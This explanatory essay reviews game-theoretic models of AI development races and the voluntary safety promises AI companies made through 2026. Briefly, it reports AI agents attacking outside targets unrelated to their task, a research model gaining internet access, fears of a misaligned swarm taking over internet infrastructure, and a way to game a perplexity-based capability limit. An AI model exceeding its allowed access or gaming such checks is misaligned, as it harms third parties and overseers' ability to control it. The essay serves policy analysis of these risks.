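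*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* limits its bargaining theory to AIs with roughly human levels of power, since much stronger AIs might have no more reason to negotiate with people than people have to negotiate with ants. The case for peace through trade is strongest in that range. For it to hold beyond that, people would have to keep offering AIs more as the AIs became stronger, or ensure that AIs would still lose a lot by attacking. Salib and Goldstein suggest one possibility in a footnote, a "dead hand" system that would automatically destroy resources valuable to AIs if they took over.

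## In theory, can rival developers hold back without being forced to?

Nobody controls the companies and states that build AI the way a platform's owner controls the agents on it. Without enforced rules, each will slow down only if it finds that doing so serves its own interests. Researchers have studied this with mathematical models since 2013. The models show which facts matter most, but they can't predict what developers will do.

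### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ (mu), and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing disaster.

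A team gets 1 unit if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Each team can improve its chance of winning by giving up a little safety. If all of them do so, nobody gets ahead, but the winner's AI is more dangerous. When n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that is more than 1. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas, when μ is 2, which means capability can vary twice as much as safety.

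| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity increase the danger, though extra teams can reduce it in some cases where teams know only their own capability. Less intuitively, information can also increase the danger, because a leader that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety to stay ahead. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

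A team with an enmity of 1 that expects to lose has little reason to be careful, because a disaster would leave it no worse off than losing the race. At any lower enmity, a disaster is worse for the team than losing. Much of the later debate is about how much worse real developers think a disaster would be.

### Harm that no company intends

The teams in that model knowingly risk a disaster, but *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how competition could lead to one without anyone choosing it. In one story, companies gradually hand their management over to AI. The automated companies work faster and trade more and more with one another, until they can run without human input. Their boards fear falling behind, so they tell the AI managers to consult them less often. The companies drift further from what people want and eventually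 use up resources that humans need but machines do not, such as drinking water and farmland.

Critch calls the pressure behind this story a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that doesn't depend on any particular company or manager. If one company became more careful, the others would take its business and the process would continue. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) similarly argues that companies can gain by using AI systems whose work nobody has checked, while the risk falls on everyone.

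AI managers that served their shareholders well could warn the boards or negotiate a slowdown with one another, so it is unclear why they would let things go so far. Critch sees the outcome as a failed bargain, in which every board would like all of them to slow down but none can make that happen. The story makes such a failure easy to imagine, but it can't show how likely it is, which depends on what each party would gain by breaking the bargain.

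### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by racing even if it is certain that its rival has stopped. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, it does better by stopping too in that case. The table shows a trust dilemma between developers A and B, with A's result listed first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
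| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does best by copying B, so there are two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both race. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, A expects 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better if p is above two thirds.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly every task, would be a trust dilemma. It assumes, as supporters of racing do, that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. A state that saw its rival about to succeed would then have reason to attack the rival's data centres before it did. An AI that could defeat a superpower would also be a mortal threat to its makers if they lost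 control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own democracy. The paper concludes that each state would prefer that nobody built superintelligence over trying to build it first.

They add that states don't need perfect trust, and that they need less of it as mutual restraint becomes more valuable. If mutual restraint were worth 10 in the table instead of 4, A would only need to think B was 22% likely to hold back. But states need more trust when holding back alone would hurt them more. If a state that held back alone got −18 instead of 0, A would have to be more than 95% sure that B would hold back.

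An example from their own paper shows how demanding this can be. In it, the United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that China is 20% likely to build it if the United States does not. It considers losing control and China building superintelligence equally bad, so it goes ahead. It would hold back only if it thought China was less than 10% likely to proceed.

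Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, defends the prisoner's dilemma reading, provided that each developer gains by continuing whatever the others do. Each may gain because it gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the harm. Suppose that speeding up earns a company 3 units and does 20 units of harm, which all companies share equally. A company among five would bear 4 units of the harm and lose by speeding up, but a company among ten would bear only 2 and gain. Dasdan also scores AI as a harder coordination problem than climate change or nuclear weapons, but the score is a rough judgement and doesn't show that each developer gains by continuing whatever the others do.

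Deciding between the two readings requires knowing whether a developer would still want to continue after its rivals had stopped. That depends on how much it would gain by winning and how likely it would be to lose control of an AI it built without hurry. The second factor somewhat weakens Katzke and Futerman's case, because a country without competitors could spend more time on safety, so continuing alone would be less dangerous than racing. It would still risk an attack from abroad and a seizure of power at home.

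The answer may also differ between companies and states. A company that falls behind may go bankrupt, but a state can survive the failure of its leading AI company. Companies may therefore face a prisoner's dilemma while their governments face a trust dilemma.

### Companies that want to keep their profits

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies that care only about profit would hold AI capabilities back so that safety work can keep up. Each company can set its speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety work advances at a steady rate, slower than full-speed development. While the more advanced company's AI is ahead of safety work, a disaster could end both companies' profits for good. Each company's progress raises its own profits and lowers its rival's by a smaller amount.

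Suppose developing at full speed raises a company's own profits at a rate of 40% a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 30%. Safety advances at half of full speed, and the risk is the same whenever AI is ahead of safety. If both companies race, their profits grow at a rate of 10% a year until there is a disaster. If they pace together, they give up half of this growth, or 5% a year. A company that slows down alone gives up half of its own 40%, or 20% a year. The 5% and 20% figures are the limits in the table.

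| Yearly risk of disaster while AI is ahead of safety | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing |
| 5% to 20% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 20% | Pacing |

In the middle range, both companies would earn more if both paced, but neither can bring this about alone. The risk depends on the more advanced company, so a company that is level with a racing rival gains no safety by slowing down. A company that is ahead gains some, but only until its rival catches up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slowed down while its rival kept racing earned about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing too. Above the upper limit, the danger is great enough that the leader does better to slow down even if its rival keeps racing.

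Companies can sustain pacing in the middle range with the grim trigger strategy, in which both race forever once either speeds up. But racing is also an equilibrium in this range, so two companies that already expect each other to race may never start pacing.

Faster safety work makes pacing easier. If safety work advanced at nine tenths of full speed, the limits in the example would fall to 1% and 4%. But if the risk starts at zero and grows in proportion to AI's lead over safety, racing can remain an equilibrium no matter how close safety work comes to full speed.

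Rivals that wait too long before slowing down may also lose the chance to do so out of self-interest. If AI is already ahead of safety, pacing has to begin with a pause, during which profits stop growing and the risk continues. Suppose the yearly risk is 10% and companies discount future profits by 15% a year. With the other numbers unchanged, they would accept a pause of up to about 3.2 years, but would race if safety needed longer to catch up.

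The figures in these examples are illustrative, and nobody knows which row of the table describes the real AI industry. Fudenberg and Koh leave out any concern the companies might have for the people a disaster would harm, and including it would favour pacing.

### The prize for coming first

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a shorter period in more detail, from when AI can automate the engineering work behind machine learning to when it outperforms top human experts in every field. Each of three labs spends 5% of its computing power on safety, chooses what share to spend on making its AI more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe in any lab destroys the business of all three. If there is no catastrophe, the labs compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value, and a lab that finishes a year before a rival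 is 2.5 times as likely as that rival to win it.

The table compares racing with two alternatives. In one, labs choose their own speed but all have the same chance of the prize. In the other, a common rule sets the research share that maximises the labs' combined value.

| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
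| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Labs race for two reasons besides ordinary impatience for profit. They want to win the prize, and each counts only a third of the danger it adds, because the other two labs bear the rest. When Gan removes the contest for the prize, the risk drops from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction achieved by the common rule. But if Gan first makes each lab count all the danger from its own research, the risk drops to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of that total reduction. The order matters because a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger gives every reward for speed, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to the danger.

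Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the extra risk. That figure falls to 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. The contest is therefore the larger cause only if racing is very dangerous. Part of its importance is also built into the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and made the contest strong enough for labs to choose a 50% research share. The model shows that impatience and shared danger alone wouldn't produce such a fast race, but it doesn't show that real labs are in one.

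More labs make the race faster because each has more rivals to take the prize from and bears a smaller share of the danger. The table covers the case where adding a lab does not in itself add danger. If each lab does add its own danger, labs may choose to do less research as their number grows, but the total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated.

Open source would remove both reasons to race if every lab published all its findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, and a lab that sped up would speed up all the others too, so it would have to consider the danger from all of them. The labs would then slow down to the pace of the common rule without being forced to. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, which would bring back part of the contest. Published findings would also help foreign rivals, an effect the model leaves out.

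A single lab achieves much less by holding back alone. If one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also achieves much less. If every lab has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, racing labs put all the rest into capability research, and the risk is still 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would cut it to 4%.

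Gan concludes that a voluntary promise to follow the common rule would not hold, since each lab would gain by speeding up again. Labs in Gan's model choose one research share for the whole period, so they cannot punish a rival that breaks its word. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can keep such a promise because they see what their rival is doing and can respond. Whether voluntary pacing is possible in theory therefore depends largely on how quickly developers would notice a breach and react to it.

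### When a pause suits a state

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) consider two states that each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Critics of a pause, such as the American Enterprise Institute, argue that a state that stopped alone would give its rival an enormous advantage. Roussel and colleagues accept that this can happen, but ask how bad a catastrophe would have to be for pausing to still be in a state's interest.

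In the paper's model, winning safely is worth 1 unit, losing is worth nothing if the winner takes all, and both states lose C units if there is a catastrophe. If the winner has raced, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. With one of the paper's settings, a state that races wins 82% of the time against an equally capable rival that pauses.

Suppose C, the harm from a catastrophe, is 1. If both states pause, each can expect 0.5 units. A state that races while the other pauses can expect 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 1), or about 0.57, so it races. If C is 3, racing while the other pauses yields only about 0.33, so each state pauses as long as its rival does. But a state that expects its rival to race still does better by racing. Raising C alone therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

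The table gives the model's results for two equal states and for a pair in which the leader would win 90% of the time if both acted the same way.

| Equal states | Leader and follower |
|---|---|
| C below 1.6: both race | C below 1.0: both race |
| C from 1.6 to 8.9: both pause or both race | C from 1.0 to 3.7: the leader pauses and the follower races |
| C above 8.9: both pause | C above 3.7: both pause |

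A pause is easier if losing is less terrible. If the loser gets 0.3 units, the limits for equal states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. They fall to 0.8 and 2.2 if the outcome of the race is less predictable, because racing then improves a state's chances of winning less.

A government that took a 15% chance of human extinction seriously would probably set C far above 9, and would then pause whatever its rival did. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a pause currently seems limited, but they argue that it is growing because people see AI as more dangerous. They cite open letters by experts, new government safety institutes and a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity. These are evidence that concern has spread, but not strong evidence of the value of C that governments act on. Roussel and colleagues also note that a government that has to win the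 next election may give little weight to long-term dangers.

### What happens when rivals hide their progress?

All three 2026 models simplify the race considerably. The table compares how they treat four complications that could make restraint harder.

| | Hidden progress | Errors about the danger | Unequal lead | New entrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh | Studied as a fixed delay | Left out | Included | Left out |
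| Gan | Left out | Left out | Left out | Compares different fixed numbers of labs |
| Roussel and colleagues | Left out | Left out | Included | Left out |

Companies can use a new model internally for months before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also study a version in which a company sees its rival's progress only after a delay. A company that breaks a promise to pace can build up a lead during the delay, and it keeps that lead even if its rival then starts to race. With the numbers from the earlier example, pacing is stable with a delay of up to about 3.3 years if the yearly risk is 10%, but only up to eight months if the risk is 6%. This version assumes that AI poses no danger before its release, so it understates the danger of a secret race if models can cause a disaster while still inside the company.

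Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another. Their teams choose a safety level only once, so they can use the information only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can also use it to catch a rival that breaks its promise. Openness is therefore more likely to help where rivals have something to enforce, such as an agreement to pace. Without that, a leader may only learn how close its rival is.

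Information about danger can also reveal progress. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models a lab that has found proof of a dangerous capability and can publish a warning. The warning lets others prepare their defences, but it also suggests that the lab is ahead, since advanced projects find such dangers more often. A rival may respond by speeding up, even though it believes the warning. Advanced labs have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often than others.

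Rewarding labs for their warnings can make rivals speed up more often. Over some range in Ding's model, doubling a lab's benefit from reporting doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that a rival speeds up after each one, so rivals speed up four times as often. But Ding also shows that voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk if a lab's only reason to publish is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, because that lab would stay silent if it expected the rival's response to do more harm than the warning did good.

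### When developers misjudge the danger

Developers in all three models know how dangerous racing is, but real developers have to guess, and they disagree. In the example based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies would pace if the yearly risk were 25%. If they believed it was 4%, they would race, which would be sensible given that belief.

Restraint can fail when states disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be, even if one of them is right. In Roussel and colleagues' model, when one of two equal states rates the harm from a catastrophe at 10 and the other rates it at 1, the first pauses whatever its rival does and the second always races. The less worried state then wins 82% of the time, so the world probably still gets an AI built in a hurry even though the cautious state slowed down.

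The problem grows with the number of developers, because a single developer that badly underestimates the danger may be enough to restart a race. If each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one does is 41%. Developers might also overestimate the danger, pause for years and needlessly delay medical or economic benefits.

### Followers and newcomers

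One developer's lead can make it easier or harder for both to hold back. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a catastrophe doesn't have to be as bad for a clear leader to be willing to pause as it would in an even race, because the leader will probably win anyway. But the follower may see that pause as its only chance to win and keep racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower also races until it catches up. The leader may wait for it and then pace alongside it, but only if safety is not too far behind and pacing is worth more than the lead it gives up.

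There is some experimental evidence that developers who are behind in a race take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which they could choose safe or unsafe development. Players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The participants were not running AI companies and could not cause a real disaster, so the experiment is evidence for the direction of the effect but not for its size in practice.

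Newcomers are harder to include in the models. A pause by the leading developers gives everyone else time to catch up, and a newcomer may never have agreed to hold back. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards artificial general intelligence, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these projects could afford to compete at the frontier. Katzke and Futerman expect that only the United States and perhaps China could build superintelligence at first, because doing so would take enormous data centres. They note that this could change if better methods greatly reduced the computing power needed.

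Even if two rivals learned to trust each other, they would still have to decide what to do about a third developer. They could let it catch up and hope that it would then slow down too, or they could speed up to stay ahead. Speeding up would end the pause, even though neither rival had broken its promise.

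## What have voluntary promises between developers achieved?

AI companies have been making public promises about safety since 2023. Most of these cover how they test and guard their models, not how fast they build them, so a company can keep every promise and still race its competitors. Researchers have measured whether companies kept their promises, as far as outsiders can see. It is harder to tell whether the companies would have done the same things without promising.

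### The promises of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included having testers attack their models before release, paying people who reported flaws, and sharing information about risks. Nine more companies joined later. The Biden administration said it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities, but there was no penalty for breaking the commitments.

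*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scores all sixteen companies based on what they have publicly disclosed. It divides the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each with concrete criteria for deciding whether a company met it. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, but the average was 52%. The average was only 17% on the promise to protect model weights from theft.

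That last figure is hard to interpret because companies have good reasons to keep their security measures secret, and a company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it scores no better than one that leaves them exposed. Although the score doesn't show how easily a thief could steal the weights, it does show that outsiders mostly couldn't check whether companies had kept the promise.

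The scores also lack a comparison with companies that made no promises. A year after the first seven companies signed, the Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024) reported more testing by simulated attack and more watermarking of AI-generated content, but said it was unclear what the commitments themselves had changed. At about the same time, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called adherence "patchy".

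Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Each promised to publish a policy defining the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. In principle, this could require a company to stop, but each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. The number of published policies is also weak evidence that companies would stop, because the promise to do so matters only once a company concludes that it cannot make a valuable model safe.

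### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

Some of these policies let a company relax its safeguards if a rival has behaved recklessly. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed this if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge that it was adjusting its safeguards, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a similar clause in 2025, under which Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate.

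There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If criminals can already get dangerous help from one company's model, strict safeguards on a second company's model prevent less harm but still lose that company customers. A promise with an exception may also be easier to keep than one that could bankrupt the company.

But the exception makes everyone's safeguards depend on the least careful developer. If one company drops its safeguards, a second may loosen its own, and a third can then cite both. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival at least rules out a race below the rival's level, unlike the earlier example, where two suppliers undercut each other's quality until both reached zero.

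Relaxing safeguards is also a weak way to punish a reckless rival. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who retaliates lowers the cheater's payoff. A company that relaxes its own safeguards mainly puts the public at greater risk, and the rival bears only its share of that risk.

Companies also write these policies themselves and can change them. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so the 2025 wording may change.

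### A plan to slow down

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable, a step the earlier promises had not included. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weaker models of that time. He now thinks models are capable enough to study, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

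Two developments had persuaded him to ask for this now. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that had nothing to do with their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's machinery. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents.
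2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, regardless of what its rivals did. This is a more serious check than the scorecard of public statements, because evaluators inside a company can examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Unlike bank supervisors, who can call on a regulator with legal powers, evaluators invited by a company can mainly report what they find.

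The limit on speed was part of the second step, which depended on other companies. Fudenberg and Koh list OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk among those who voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. But a company gives up nothing by supporting a joint slowdown until the others agree to one.

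Critics saw a conflict of interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself, pointing out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's own argument partly supports the suspicion, since he wrote that pacing would give developers time without sacrificing their commercial advantage. A rule that holds every developer to the same speed also keeps the followers behind. This is a reason to have someone other than the developers write the rule, but it doesn't make the race less dangerous.

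By November, Amodei was calling for legislation, and his outline for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* included speed limits. He reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken first steps towards following the rest of the outline voluntarily. He hoped to formalize those steps over time.

### The White House accord and the Paris Call

Companies signed two broader agreements that autumn. The table compares them with the other promises.

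| Promise | Who checks | What follows a breach | Limit on speed or capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Outside researchers, from public information | Bad publicity | None |
| Anthropic's first step, September 2026 | Evaluators inside the company | Evaluators report it | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Company staff, an outside auditor and a board committee | The board committee has the problem fixed | None |
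| Paris Call, November 2026 | National authorities and outside evaluators | Nothing specified | None |
| OpenAI's proposal, November 2026 | Not yet agreed | Not yet agreed | A limit on capability |

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Anthropic, xAI and Meta signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

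Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord creates no new legal requirements, but it leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law.

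An outside auditor could still do a lot of good, particularly in a company whose managers have ignored their own staff. But under the accord the auditor reports to the company's board. A rival that never sees the report can't tell whether the company has kept its promises, so it has no more reason than before to trust the company. Gan also finds that the accord would not slow the race in his model, because each lab still gains as much by speeding up, though the audits could reduce risk by improving safety work.

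The Paris Call for AI safety and security followed on 9 November, and governments signed it as well. The first list of signatories had six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), which took it from the Canadian prime minister's office. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine countries and nine companies, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitting the Japanese company Sakana AI.

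Both lists include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Neither includes the United States or China, nor Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese company. Of the six companies in the White House accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI also signed in Paris.

The developers in Paris promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build ways of shutting models down, even during training and internal use. Together with governments, they also promised to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format, which would make it easier to compare different companies' models.

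Their promise about outside evaluation is much weaker. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could refuse every evaluator and still argue that it had kept this promise. The signatories also recognise the value of better arrangements for sharing news of serious incidents, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The text sets no deadlines or penalties. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the agreement lacks means of enforcement, which is hard to dispute based on the wording alone.

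### A shared limit, and how to measure it

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the leading companies agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. The companies could raise the limit as they became more confident in their safety methods and as people's own abilities grew. Before each increase, they would have to show that their safeguards worked, a condition also described by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding.

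Such a limit needs a number that everyone can measure. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using perplexity as part of the basis, as the Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the n words that actually came next, then

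perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Suppose a language model gave three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

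The measure has some advantages. Any developer can calculate it as a single number, and a model tested on new text can't do well by memorising answers, as it could with a fixed set of exam questions. Perplexity also tends to fall as companies train larger models on more data, so it could give warning of a jump in ability before anyone has tested the model on real tasks.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which can make a model much better at programming, for instance, without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company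 near the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and put the computing power into reinforcement learning instead.

A company could cheat more directly by mixing the model's predictions half and half with random guesses from a vocabulary of 100,000 words. Every probability in the example above would fall by about half, and the perplexity would double to 8. The model would look much weaker, but it would still rank the words in the same order and choose the same most likely word each time. Inspectors with access to the model could catch this trick but might miss subtler ones, so a shared limit depends on inspection as well as on a good measure.

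One immediate benefit of the exchange was that two close rivals published comparable figures about their models. But the companies have not agreed on what to limit. This is again the problem of several possible deals, because both companies may prefer any shared limit to none and still fail to settle on one, especially if each measure would restrict one company sooner than the other.

### When one company stops on its own

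OpenAI had already shown that a company can pause development without waiting for its rivals. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes what changed afterwards. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. These are real improvements, and OpenAI made them without an agreement with anyone.

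The pauses are evidence that a developer in a race will sometimes give up time for safety, but weaker evidence that developers would accept a long slowdown. OpenAI paused after a failure in its own systems that it had to repair anyway to protect itself, and it kept selling its products. On 29 September, during the second pause, it presented many new products at its annual developer conference. On the same day, Altman announced that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", though the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

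The delay to its models probably also did the company little harm. No one has published an estimate of the harm, but Gan's model allows a rough one. If three equal labs compete for the prize and one finishes 12 days after the other two, its chance of winning falls from 33.3% to about 32.7%. If it finishes a year late, its chance falls to about 17%. A company could easily accept a 12-day delay but refuse a year-long one.

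No rival is known to have stopped training in response. Amodei had written that every leading company should act as if the attack by OpenAI's agents had happened to it, but in November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. OpenAI's example may have influenced other companies in less visible ways, such as by prompting them to check their own containment, but two short pauses in two months are too few to tell.

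### Why competition law can discourage a slowdown

Companies that want to slow down together face a legal obstacle that a company acting alone does not. Competition law forbids many agreements between rivals to limit what they offer customers. This could include an agreement to release better models more slowly, even if its purpose is to prevent a disaster. Amodei acknowledges that some of the coordination he wants is "legally challenging" and would need government support.

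The legal concern is reasonable, because a group of AI companies that agreed to slow down could save money on research and go on charging for old models. The common rule in Gan's model leaves out what customers lose by waiting and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. Real companies might ignore the same losses and choose a speed slower or faster than the public would want. A court would also have trouble telling an honest safety agreement from a cartel that used safety as an excuse.

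In November 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of competition-law experts whether such agreements need special protection. Most of them, quoted anonymously in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), opposed a formal exemption but said they would welcome guidance from the competition agencies.

The argument for some protection is that companies may avoid useful cooperation for fear of a lawsuit. Even one of the experts who opposed an exemption conceded this. Another thought that explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance to prevent a slippery slope. It is also unclear whether safety is a defence. One expert cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to weigh safety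 against the loss of competition. If judges took the same view of AI, a company could not use its good intentions as a defence.

On the other side, one expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for standards that reduced competition. Others thought that existing law leaves room for legitimate cooperation, for example through a standards organisation, and that Congress would probably write a clumsy exemption. One argued that the leading developers had proved they lack the incentives to keep AI safe, and so should be regulated in advance rather than permitted to coordinate.

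The experts who favoured guidance suggested that companies ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. This would suit a narrow agreement, such as a shared test that every model must pass before release. It would be less reassuring for a broad agreement on the speed of development, because a letter from one agency doesn't stop customers or states from suing.

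The panel was small, and the Chamber's members include companies with an interest in the answer. Still, the division it describes matches what companies have done. They have promised to share information, hold regular meetings on standards and admit auditors, all of which are fairly safe legally, but they have not agreed to limit how fast they develop AI. The law can't be the whole explanation, because those promises also cost companies the least money.

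### Where promises have helped

Amodei thinks good practices spread between companies through competition for staff and customers, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do so. His evidence is anecdotal and he has a stake in the claim, but the mechanism is plausible because a company competing for scarce researchers has a selfish reason to copy what they value.

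The same mechanism works best for practices that outsiders can see and that require little sacrifice. A recruit can easily find out whether a company publishes its test results, but would find it much harder to learn whether the company is holding back a more powerful model. Holding one back might also drive away other recruits who want to work on the most advanced systems.

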